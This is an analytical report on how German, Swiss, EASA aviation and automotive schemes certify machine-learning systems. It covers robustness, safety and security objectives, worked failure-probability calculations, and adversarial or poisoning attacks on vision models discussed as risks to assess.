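An adversarial input belongs to both dimensions. Poretschkin and colleagues assign its cause, a weakness in the model, to reliability, but they also treat a deliberate attack as a breach of integrity, which calls for conventional IT security. If the threat is a truck painted so that the camera does not detect it, the applicant would have to document the following:

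| Step | Reliability: robustness | Safety and security: integrity and availability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | How often and how strongly such inputs could occur, and the damage from a wrong output | Plausible attacks, their probability and damage, and whether leaked data or model parameters would make them easier |
| Criteria | How much disturbance the detector must tolerate, with metrics and target ranges | Limits on expected damage, rules for access to data, and any limit on queries |
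| Data | Suitable test images, including altered ones | Checksums or signatures against tampering; encryption of training data and model weights |
| Component | Training that increases robustness, and test results | No measures |
| Embedding | Tests of the installed system under disturbance | Secure storage and communication, and protection against malware, including attack software |
| Operation | Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Access rights, logs, and a procedure for breaches, such as retraining the model if its weights leak |

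The robustness column includes a useful safeguard against tests that make a model look more robust than it is. If the applicant used similar images for training and testing, the documents must discuss whether the test could reveal that the model had only learned the pattern of the disturbance. The catalogue's example is a model trained on images rotated by 90 degrees, which may still fail on images rotated by 45 degrees. Similarly, a detector that does well against the attack method it was trained on may do badly against another.

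Risks from attackers are harder to analyse than risks from the weather. A manufacturer can look up how often it snows but has no records of how often people paint trucks to fool cameras. For integrity risks, Poretschkin and colleagues partly deal with this by telling applicants to assume frequent incidents, especially when an attacker can automate them. The applicant still has to multiply a guessed probability by a damage figure, and no criterion requires an estimate of how much time, skill or equipment the attack would take. An applicant might also argue that adversarial inputs matter less on a fenced-off building site, since the catalogue describes them as especially relevant for systems open to the public.

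Many of the integrity measures would do little against the paint. Encrypting the weights and limiting queries make it harder to study the certified model. But the demonstration camera uses an off-the-shelf detector trained on public images, so an attacker could train a similar detector and search for a pattern that fools it. That pattern would have a fair chance of fooling the certified model too.

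The functional safety risk area is more useful here, although it is about accidents. The embedding could compare each frame with earlier ones and react when a truck suddenly vanishes, or it could use a second sensor. In a related example from the catalogue, someone deceives a face recognition system with a photograph. A check for blinking would be a reliability measure, while an infrared camera or laser scanner would belong to safety and security.

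### What the merger keeps together and what it hides

The second sensor is the best argument for treating safety and security as one dimension. It stops the machine whether fog or paint made the camera miss the truck, and an engineer who plans for both together is less likely to buy two devices or leave a case that neither covers. The catalogue also lets applicants refer back to a document instead of rewriting it for each risk area.

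The catalogue only partly merges safety and security, because functional safety and integrity keep separate criteria and assessments. They are combined in two places. Under control of dynamics, a single emergency procedure covers accidents and security incidents, and in the summary, the applicant has to judge the remaining risks of the whole dimension collectively. A buyer who reads only that the remaining risk in safety and security is "acceptable" cannot tell whether a fallback failed too often in testing or whether too many people can change the model. The protection requirement has the same weakness, since a single rating covers both safety and security and depends on possible damage, not on whether anyone has a motive to attack.

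The difference in the number of tests is more serious. Half of the 14 functional safety measures call for a test, but only one of the 15 for integrity and availability does, and it concerns how the application handles a flood of requests. The tests with adversarial inputs are all under reliability, which follows from the line between component and embedding. This placement will not mislead an assessor who knows the catalogue, but it could easily mislead a customer. A customer who commissioned only the safety and security part of an assessment, expecting it to cover attacks, would get policies, access lists and encryption, but no attempt to fool the model.

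### Two other groupings in Germany

Other German texts draw the boundaries differently. *Certification of AI systems*, a 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, published by the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, proposes six minimum criteria for certification. One of them combines functional security, safety, product safety and reliability. This is fine as a heading for a policy discussion, but nobody could test it as it stands. Germany has different specialists for these subjects, such as the TÜV inspection companies for functional safety and the BSI for IT security, so a scheme would have to divide the criterion before assigning the work.

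The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) groups security with robustness and lists reliability separately. This grouping works well for attacks on models, because it places robustness to manipulated inputs alongside security rather than in a separate dimension. It works less well for unintentional disturbances such as snow and sensor noise.

### MISSION KI: cybersecurity gets its own dimension

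A newer German standard does separate safety and security. In November 2025, MISSION KI, a federal initiative, presented a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. VDE, a German technology association that also writes standards and tests products, helped develop it with Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). The test criteria draw on the Fraunhofer catalogue, AIC4 and an earlier VDE specification, according to the OECD's *MISSION KI* page, which is part of a collection of tools that the OECD does not vet.

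The standard again has six dimensions, but it moves safety into reliability and leaves cybersecurity on its own:

| Dimension | Criteria | What they cover, in VDE's description |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety | Correct and reproducible results, tolerance of noise and unusual inputs, a controlled stop when the system cannot cope, and plans for disruptions |
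| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to AI-specific attacks and security | Protection against manipulation, attacks and misuse by technical, organisational and legal means |

The descriptions come from VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026). Even these don't fully separate accidents from attacks, because VDE puts the prevention of accidental data breaches under cybersecurity. The painted truck would most naturally count as an AI-specific attack, though an assessor could also use it to test robustness to unusual inputs.

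Each criterion breaks down into indicators and then into observable items. The assessor grades these items from A, the best, to D, which means the system does not meet the requirement. The grades combine into a rating for the criterion, and the protection need sets the minimum rating, which is A when the need is high. Strong accuracy therefore cannot make up for weak resistance to attacks, and the separate cybersecurity result shows a buyer where the weakness is.

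The separation also has limits. Reliability always applies, but an applicant can leave out all or part of another dimension if the protection needs analysis allows it, so some systems may pass without any assessment of attacks. The building-site camera might not be eligible, since a device that keeps a driverless machine from hitting people may well count as high-risk. According to the OECD page, the standard is designed for self-assessment and outside validation is optional, so an A for resistance to attacks may mean only that the developers tried and failed to fool their own system.

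## Aviation: the EASA objectives for machine learning

In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for a new aircraft system; self-assessment is not enough. Aviation authorities have had decades to work out what evidence to demand, but machine learning does not fit that practice well. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024, 283 pages) sets out what applicants should show instead. The paper is only guidance, but until there are binding rules, EASA can apply it to individual projects, for instance through special conditions for one type of aircraft.

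### Software before machine learning

An aircraft safety assessment starts with a list of failure conditions, such as the loss of every display in the cockpit. Engineers rate each condition by the severity of its effects, and more severe conditions must be rarer. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits per flight hour are about 10⁻⁵ for major failure conditions, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic.

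Engineers can estimate these probabilities for hardware from records of how often similar parts break. Software does not wear out, but a programming error gives the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances occur, and nobody knows how often they will. Testing cannot establish the probability either, because by the rule of three it would take three billion flight hours without a failure to support a figure of one in a billion. Aviation safety assessments, as EASA describes them, treat only hardware as subject to random failure and do not quantify software reliability.

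A development assurance level (DAL) replaces the number. It sets how rigorously developers must work, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E (no effect on safety). At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and people who did not do the work must check more of them. If the developers follow the process, the safety engineers accept that the risk of a dangerous error is low enough, and their probability calculation covers only the hardware and the data that the software receives. They guard against remaining errors through the design of the system, for example by ensuring that one error cannot disable both a function and its backup.

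This works because a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that cover them. A neural network learns to recognise a vehicle on the runway from examples, so no specific lines of code implement that requirement. EASA therefore adds a process for data and training, which it calls learning assurance. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, EASA also asks for an estimated failure probability for the model, as is done for hardware such as a pump but not for conventional software.

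### The 130 objectives

Issue 02 covers EASA's Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works in a team with a person. The counts below come from the tables in its Chapter D.

| Group | Objectives | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Description and classification | 7 | Users, tasks, limits of use, AI level |
| Safety assessment | 3 | SA-01 to SA-03 |
| Information security | 3 | IS-01 to IS-03 |
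| Ethics | 8 | Overreliance, data protection, bias, loss of skills, environment |
| Learning assurance | 54 | Requirements, data, training, testing, installation |
| Explainability for developers and investigators | 9 | Methods, monitoring, recorded data |
| Explainability for end users | 10 | Form, detail and timing of explanations |
| Human factors | 34 | Teamwork, speech and gesture, errors, failures |
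| Safety risk mitigation | 2 | Extra protection where the evidence is incomplete |
| Total | 130 | |

Learning assurance covers what the Swiss and German catalogues call reliability. EASA wants it to show that the system behaves as intended, performs well enough, and handles new and disturbed inputs. Of the 54 objectives, 10 concern planning, requirements and architecture, 9 concern data, 16 concern training and checking the model, and 12 concern turning the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft. Another 3 apply to reused or ready-made models and 2 to surrogate models, which imitate another model. Configuration management and quality assurance have one each.

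No applicant would have to meet all 54 objectives. One applies only to unsupervised learning, for example, and a manufacturer that trains a detector from scratch on labelled images, with no surrogate model, would have to meet 48. Some of these repeat each other. The applicant tests performance, stability, robustness and compliance with requirements on the trained model, and then again on the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. The tests are repeated because engineers often compress a model to fit it onto aircraft hardware, and compression can change its outputs.

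The objectives also vary in how easily an assessor can check them. DM-06 calls for separate data sets for training, validation and testing, and an assessor can look for overlaps. Under LM-04, the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are limits on how much worse the model could do on new data than on its training data. An assessor needs statistics to check the calculation, and the objective doesn't specify how tight the bounds have to be.

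LM-13, on robustness "in adverse conditions", includes tests with adversarial inputs. The most direct test of an attack on the model is therefore listed outside security, as it is in the Swiss and German catalogues.

### SA-01 and its nine means of compliance

Objective SA-01 is for the applicant to carry out a safety assessment that covers whatever machine learning adds. EASA lists nine means of compliance for it, which it calls "anticipated" because it expects to refine them. The example in the last column is a hypothetical camera that warns pilots about to land if a vehicle is on the runway.

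| Means of compliance | What the applicant does | Invented runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assurance level | Sets the level from the severity of a failure, down to the part that contains the model | Level C, because the crew and the control tower also watch the runway |
| 2. Metrics | Chooses performance measures that also reflect reliability | Share of frames in which the model misses a vehicle |
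| 3. Inputs outside the stated conditions | Detects them and keeps the operation safe | A monitor marks the camera "unavailable" in fog |
| 4. Sources of uncertainty | Lists them and separates missing knowledge from randomness in the data | Too few images of rain at dusk; sensor noise |
| 5. Effects of uncertainty | Reduces randomness where practical and assesses the rest for the whole system | A better sensor, and an allowance for the remaining noise |
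| 6. Failure modes | Lists the ways the part can fail and how to detect them | Missed vehicle, false alarm, late alarm |
| 7. Metrics and safety | Turns the metrics into cautious failure probabilities | Chance that no warning comes |
| 8. Generalisation and safety | Adds a margin for performance on new data | A higher assumed miss rate |
| 9. Verification | Checks that the finished system meets the safety requirements | Tests of the camera, its monitor and its backup |

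The third means depends on a distinction that the other schemes do not make. EASA uses "operational design domain" for the conditions in which the part containing the model should work, and "operational domain" for those in which the whole system should work. The system's domain can be wider. For example, if fog is outside the camera's domain but inside the system's, a radar could take over. If fog is outside both, the system cannot perform its function, and the crew needs an alert and a procedure. Monitoring these limits is fairly easy for a few sensor readings but much harder for images, because an image does not include a direct measurement of fog.

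The learning assurance objectives deal with missing knowledge (the "too few images" in the fourth item), which the applicant can reduce by collecting more data. Randomness such as sensor noise cannot be eliminated completely, so the safety assessment has to allow for it.

The ninth means includes a warning about duplication. Engineers have long used two independent units so that one can fail without harm. But two neural networks in separate units may miss the same vehicle, particularly if they were trained on the same images. The applicant should therefore check that the networks' errors are uncorrelated, not just that the units are separate.

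### From an error rate to a failure probability

EASA also outlines how to convert a model's error rate into a failure probability that a safety engineer can use. All the figures below are invented.

The engineers rate a missing warning as a major failure condition, which may occur at most 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. Suppose there is one landing per flight hour and a vehicle is on the runway in one of every 1,000 landings. The camera may then fail to warn in at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁻³ = 0.01, or one in 100, of the landings with a vehicle on the runway.

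Next they measure how often the model misses a vehicle in a single frame. On the training images, this in-sample error is 0.020. What matters in service is the out-of-sample error, the average error on new images from the same conditions:

out-of-sample error ≤ in-sample error + generalisation gap

One way to find the gap is to use images that the model has not seen. On 31,000 such images, the model misses 0.023, which is 0.003 more than in training. That figure is itself an estimate and needs a margin. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin at 95% confidence for *n* independent images:

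margin = √(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*) = √(3.0 ÷ 62,000) ≈ 0.007

The gap is therefore at most 0.003 + 0.007 = 0.010, and the miss rate per frame is at most 0.030. This upper bound is three times the limit of 0.01, but a single missed frame does not necessarily cause a missed warning.

The route then covers the ordinary software that processes the model's output. Suppose this software sounds the alarm if the model detects the vehicle in any of three frames. If misses were independent, the model would miss the vehicle in all three with a probability of 0.030³, or about 0.00003, and the camera would pass easily. But a grey van on wet concrete that is hard to see in one frame is probably hard to see in the next. If a share *s* of the misses last through all three frames, the failure probability is roughly 0.030 × *s*, so the camera passes only if *s* is below one third. Engineers can write down and test this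 requirement, which they could not have found from the average miss rate alone.

They also have to look for conditions where errors cluster. Suppose that 5% of the training images show rain at dusk, and the model misses a quarter of the vehicles in them. It then misses only 0.8% of the vehicles in the other images. If the manufacturer excludes rain at dusk from the operational design domain and the gap stays at 0.010, the limit on the miss rate falls from 0.030 to about 0.018, and the camera passes if no more than about 55% of misses persist. The model has not improved, and the crew no longer gets a warning in rain at dusk, when a van is hard to see from the cockpit.

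The final figure is less well supported than the failure rate of a pump, though it looks similar. EASA points out that such error rates are averages over inputs, and acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. But the agency also notes that failure data for hardware are often imprecise and that engineers handle this by being cautious. This analysis does not cover an attacker, who can deliberately hide a particular van and so raise both *s* and the miss rate to 1 for that van.

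The same arithmetic shows why the highest levels are out of reach for now. If a missing warning were catastrophic, the limit would be one in a million such landings instead of one in 100. A Hoeffding margin that small would take about 1.5 trillion independent images. Even if the model made no errors at all, the rule of three would still require about three million images of vans on runways.

### Safety after entry into service

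SA-02 and SA-03 cover monitoring after approval. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data the system needs to record. Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold. For aircraft, EASA suggests handling this like the periodic maintenance checks that a safety assessment can already depend on.

For the runway camera, the assumptions would include one vehicle per 1,000 landings and a miss rate of no more than 0.030. The manufacturer could easily count alarms, but misses are harder to count because the camera has no record of a van it did not detect. The data would have to include stored images or outside evidence, such as reports from crews and control towers. EASA asks for data on near misses, and an assessor should check that these data don't depend on the camera detecting the near misses.

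### The three security objectives

The security objectives follow the usual order of risk management. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies the information security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. IS-02 calls for a documented approach to mitigating them. Under IS-03, the applicant verifies that the resulting controls reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

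EASA lists evasion, poisoning, and "oracle" attacks as the ones to consider. In an oracle attack, someone sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. This may do no harm in itself, but it can help an attacker copy the model or design a better evasion attack. For controls, EASA refers to a list from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Listing evasion explicitly is useful because the existing aircraft security rules concentrate on "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. Someone who paints a pattern on a van acts on purpose and without permission, but does nothing electronic. An applicant could therefore argue that the older rules do not cover this, but that would be hard to argue under IS-01.

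Even so, the security objectives are much less detailed than SA-01. Where the assessment needs numbers, SA-01 leads to a probability that an assessor can compare with a limit. IS-01 to IS-03 lead to a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, by the definition in the product's certification specifications. These three objectives don't set out how much skill, time or equipment an attacker might have, or how hard a tester should try. One applicant could verify a control with an afternoon of standard attacks, another could verify the same control with six months of work by specialists, and both could honestly report that they had met IS-03.

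EASA gives STRIP as an example of a way to check a model for poisoning before it enters service, but this check can easily miss a poisoned model. STRIP blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer barely changes, the input may contain a hidden trigger that an attacker trained the model to respond to. Because STRIP detects inputs that carry a trigger, a tester who runs it only on clean images would probably find nothing, even if the model had been poisoned.

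EASA writes that no commonly recognised measure has been "proved to be effective in all cases", and that the protection of a machine-learning application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. A control that passes certification may therefore be obsolete long before the aircraft retires.

The agency's answer is to design systems that are resilient and "capable of failing safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks. For the runway camera, this could mean adding a radar that detects vehicles without machine learning, or using a landing procedure that never treats the absence of a camera alert as proof that the runway is clear. This seems the right approach because it doesn't require predicting the attack, though the backup must not share the camera's weakness, and the system or the crew must be able to act in time. A monitor that checks for unusual inputs may not help,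 since an attacker can search for a pattern that causes the detector to err without triggering the monitor.

A backup does not exempt an applicant from the security objectives either. EASA has a separate group of objectives, safety risk mitigation, for applicants who cannot fully meet those on learning assurance or explainability. These applicants can monitor the model's output and switch to a traditional backup. EASA does not allow such mitigation to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. The radar can count as a security control under IS-02, but the applicant still has to identify the attacks and verify that the radar works against them.

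The small number of security objectives is less worrying because general rules on aircraft security already apply, and two EU regulations require aviation organisations to manage information security risks. EASA adds a provision under which organisations continuously assess threats such as poisoned data sets and inputs designed to overload a model. This provision is not among the 130 objectives because EASA counts provisions for organisations separately.

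### Two grades and a temporary bar

Chapter D states how strictly each objective applies at each assurance level. Depending on the level, the applicant should satisfy the objective with independence, meaning that someone other than the developer checks it, should satisfy it without independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it. Which objectives apply also depends on the AI level, and some apply only when the system makes decisions or shares authority with a person.

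Some areas also grade the security objectives by security assurance level (SAL), which applies to security measures and runs from 1 to 3. SAL 3 is the strictest grade, whereas the strictest assurance level is AL 1. The least strict treatment under the assurance levels leaves an objective to the applicant's discretion, but under the security levels the applicant has to negotiate it with the authority, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient check quietly.

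For now, EASA excludes machine learning from the most critical uses. It cites little experience with the guidance and a lack of means of compliance for some difficult objectives at the highest levels. The table matches the grades for aircraft with two scales for air traffic systems, AL and SWAL, as Chapter D does.

| AL | DAL (aircraft) | SWAL | Does EASA initially accept machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
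| 1 | A | 1 | No |
| 2 | B | – | No |
| 3 | C | 2 | Only under the aircraft scale |
| 4 | – | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | D | 4 | Yes |

The chapter treats the three grades in the third row as equivalent, but the prohibition covers only AL 3 and SWAL 2, not level C. A model in an aircraft can therefore proceed when a control-centre model with an equivalent grade cannot.

In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes lower the level of a component if an independent one backs it up. EASA does not allow this within the part that contains the model, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by replacing one level A network with two level C networks. The agency plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

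### Checking every input: Safety Nets

Collision avoidance is a natural candidate for lifting the bar. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the statistical problem for some collision avoidance systems. The paper is about ACAS X, a planned family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A wrong instruction could steer a pilot towards the other aircraft.

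ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that engineers compute in advance. The raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes, and even a horizontal version reduced by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 GB. A current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

A Safety Net, in Christensen and colleagues' version, keeps the network and corrects it:

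1. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They run it on every entry and compare the answers.
3. They store the entries it got wrong in a smaller table.
4. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

The team tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes, and the networks alone were right on at least 97% of the data. With the corrections added, the system gave the right answer on every entry. It was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than 10 times smaller for VCAS. With a poor network, the system would still be right on every entry, but it would need a larger table of corrections.

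This changes the kind of evidence needed for the learning assurance objectives. The runway camera needed a margin because its test images were a sample. Here the test covers every input in the table, so the generalisation gap on those inputs is zero. The requirements are also complete, because the table gives the right answer for each situation. Christensen and colleagues describe fully correct output as an EASA requirement, but the concept paper requires less. Its objectives on error rates and generalisation bounds would make little sense if a model were never allowed to be wrong.

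The method needs a small input space. HCAS has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the time to the closest approach and the previous advice, which has five possible values. If each of the other four had 50 values, there would be 50⁴ × 5, or about 31 million, situations, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which is a number with more than 24,000 digits. That is too many to test, and there is no table of the right answers for them.

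Real aircraft also fly between the grid points. Christensen and colleagues note that their check certifies agreement only at the points, whereas an earlier study used formal verification to cover the continuous regions between them. That study needed heavy restrictions, including fixed speeds and a single value for the time to closest approach, and still had 304,000 regions to check. The full specifications of ACAS X have state spaces up to 10,000 times larger than those of HCAS and VCAS. The check also guarantees only agreement with the table, so the Safety Net will reproduce any bad advice in the table.

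Exhaustive checking also helps with security. The engineers have already found and corrected every mistake the network makes at the grid points, so an attacker cannot find one that reaches the pilot. This rules out evasion in the narrow sense. An attacker who forges the other aircraft's position can still make the system give advice that suits the forged position rather than the real one, so the applicant would need to protect the sensors and radio signals by other means.

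EASA's present limit is based on assurance level, regardless of the quality of the evidence, and it excludes systems that can cause a catastrophe. A Safety Net would not overcome this limit on its own, so the method is better seen as a candidate for one of the missing means of compliance. Christensen and colleagues report that other researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional development assurance up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs.

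### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, as Issue 02 does. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the notice introduces technology-independent requirements, including some on transparency and human oversight, instead of adapting existing regulations.

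The three safety and three security objectives are less visible in the agency's recent account of the framework. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) groups the framework under the four themes of AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. It describes the safety assessment as something AI assurance must link to. Cybersecurity has no theme of its own, although cyber threats come up among the questions about monitoring a system in use. The paper does not list individual objectives, but the general aviation rules on safety and security still apply, even where a topic has no heading.

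Some objectives have moved between groups. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows overreliance moving from ethics to human factors, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI from ethics to explainability. As in the Swiss scheme, such moves change the number of objectives in each group more than they change the applicant's work.

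*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported a three-month consultation on the notice and a second proposal planned for 2026. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

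On 3 June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. This makes the fallback harder to design, because there may be nobody in the cockpit to look out of the window when the camera fails. Waller dates the consolidation phase, including the rulemaking, from 2024 to 2027, so applicants who want approval before the rules are ready will have to agree the details with the agency project by project.

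## Road vehicles: separate standards for safety and cybersecurity

The car industry has separate standards for safety and security, each with its own vocabulary and way of calculating risk, whereas EASA deals with both in one document. If a self-driving car drives past a stop sign, the standard that applies depends on why the car missed the sign.

| Document | Subject | What the manufacturer does | Status |
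|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Grades hazards and traces safety requirements to tests | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault, because the design falls short | Looks for situations that trigger dangerous behaviour and reduces the risk | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in safety-related functions | Argues, with evidence, that the AI is safe enough | Voluntary and provisional |
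| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Analyses threats, sets security goals and verifies them | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | Runs a certified management system and protects each vehicle type | Law in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | Runs an audited safety management system and submits a safety case | Not yet in force |

Under the four voluntary documents, a manufacturer or supplier can hire a certifier to assess a component, such as a brake controller, or the process behind it. Under Regulation 155, a national approval authority certifies the manufacturer's management system and then approves each vehicle type. Certification of a brake controller can support the application, but it does not replace either step.

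### Faults, glare and AI

ISO 26262 covers unreasonable risk from "malfunctioning behaviour", such as a broken camera or a crashed program. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a car can comply fully with this standard and still cause accidents if its behavioural logic is wrong. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, addresses this problem. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes two kinds of insufficiency that ISO 21448 covers. One is incomplete requirements, for instance if nobody specified what the car should do when a lorry half hides a sign. The other is technical limitations, such as a camera that cannot cope with low sun.

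Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort events into four groups: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. They then try to find and reduce the unsafe events, including those nobody has thought of yet. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives misclassification by an object detector as an example of what the standard covers.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 keeps insufficiencies separate from faults because the two need different countermeasures. For example, adding a second identical camera helps if the first one breaks, but not if the sun dazzles both.

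The two standards still overlap in some cases. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental disturbances to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside the camera involves both. A camera that loses its calibration with age could fall under either, depending on the safety analysis. This overlap is dangerous if the teams applying the two standards each assume that the other has examined the camera.

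ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts and extends both standards for AI. It adds a method for deriving safety requirements for machine learning, safety analysis of data sets, and measures for when the car is in use. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the older standards. It gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Instead, the manufacturer writes an assurance argument for each project. The document is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which is provisional and which ISO must turn into a full standard within six years or withdraw.

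### Cybersecurity as a condition of approval

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as covering threat analysis, security goals and verification over the vehicle's lifecycle. The standard sets out a process and minimum criteria, but *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) cites an analysis that found it too abstract. The survey also notes that ISO 26262 addresses cybersecurity only where it interfaces with functional safety, so neither standard can replace the other.

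*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the legal requirements for cybersecurity. It applies to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. The approval authority first checks the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and issues a certificate valid for at most three years. The system must cover each vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type is off the road.

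For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then submits a risk assessment, which must consider the 67 numbered examples of attacks and weaknesses in Annex 5 as well as "any other relevant risk". The authority reviews the documents and tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The authority tests by sampling and concentrates on the risks that the assessment rates as high, so it may not test for an attack that the manufacturer overlooked.

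After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the management-system certificate. These rules address a problem EASA raised for aircraft, where protection can become obsolete long before the product does.

The regulation does not require compliance with ISO/SAE 21434. A footnote lists ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 (the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448) as examples of the risk-assessment knowledge that an authority's staff should have.

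### Two calculations for a missed stop sign

Suppose a driverless car relies on a camera to detect stop signs, misses one and enters a junction in front of crossing traffic. The ratings and figures for this example are invented.

ISO 26262 grades the hazard by three factors:

| Factor | Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 to S3 | S3 | A side impact can kill |
| Exposure | E0 to E4 | E4 | The car meets such junctions on almost every trip |
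| Controllability | C0 to C3 | C3 | There is no driver, and the crossing traffic has little time to react |

The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard uses a table to assign the level, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer as long as none is zero. A sum of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, while a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. Here the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the hazard gets the strictest level, D. If the car had a driver and at least 99% of drivers would brake in time, controllability would be C1 and the level would fall to B.

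Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous, not how often the camera fails. The grade determines how rare failures must be. For random hardware failures at level D, the usual target is a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

If glare causes the miss, no part has failed, so the engineers turn to ISO 21448. It also considers severity and controllability, but it does not assign an ASIL. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and shows that the car meets it. Suppose the limit is one serious injury per 100 million hours from stop signs missed in glare. The car passes two stop signs an hour, one sign in 200 is in strong glare, and one miss in 100 leads to a serious injury. With a miss rate in glare of *p*, the calculation is:

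serious injuries per hour = 2 × 0.005 × *p* × 0.01 = 0.0001 × *p*

To stay below 10⁻⁸, *p* must be below 0.0001, or one miss in 10,000 signs in glare. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need to test about 30,000 such signs without a miss to show this. At one such sign every 100 hours, that would take three million hours of ordinary driving, so the manufacturer would have to seek out glare or simulate it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds that ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn a limit for the whole vehicle into requirements for its components, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend factors like these.

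Suppose someone puts a sticker on the sign, with a pattern that makes the detector miss it. The figure of one sign in 200 has no useful equivalent here, because the attacker chooses the sign. The attacker also looks for a pattern that works nearly every time, so *p* is close to 1. If 100 of these cars pass the sign each day, the same injury rate gives 100 × 1 × 0.01, or about one serious injury a day.

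ISO/SAE 21434 replaces frequency with attack feasibility. The analyst rates the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, and the feasibility as very low, low, medium or high. The analyst can rate feasibility by attack potential, a score for the attacker's effort. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact has a risk value of 2 at very low feasibility, 3 at low, 4 at medium and 5 at high.

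| | Glare | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Death | Death |
| How often it occurs | One sign in 200 | No figure |
| Miss rate | An average over signs in glare | As high as the attacker can make it |
| Attacker's effort | Not relevant | Determines feasibility |
| Result | At most one miss in 10,000 | Risk value from 2 to 5 |

Designing the sticker for the first time may take months, expert skills and a copy of the detector, so an analyst might rate the attack's feasibility as low, which gives a risk value of 3. If the designer publishes the pattern, anyone with a printer can use it. Feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5, although neither the car nor the road has changed. Publication has no such effect on how often glare occurs.

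However, the method rates an attack by its feasibility rather than its probability, so it counts an easy attack as a high risk even if hardly anyone wants to carry it out. For example, many people could remove a stop sign with a spanner, but very few do. Rating attacks this way is reasonably cautious when nobody has data on motives, but it means a manager cannot compare a risk value of 5 with a miss rate of one in 10,000. Someone has to analyse the two problems together to decide which to fix first.

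### Where the sticker belongs

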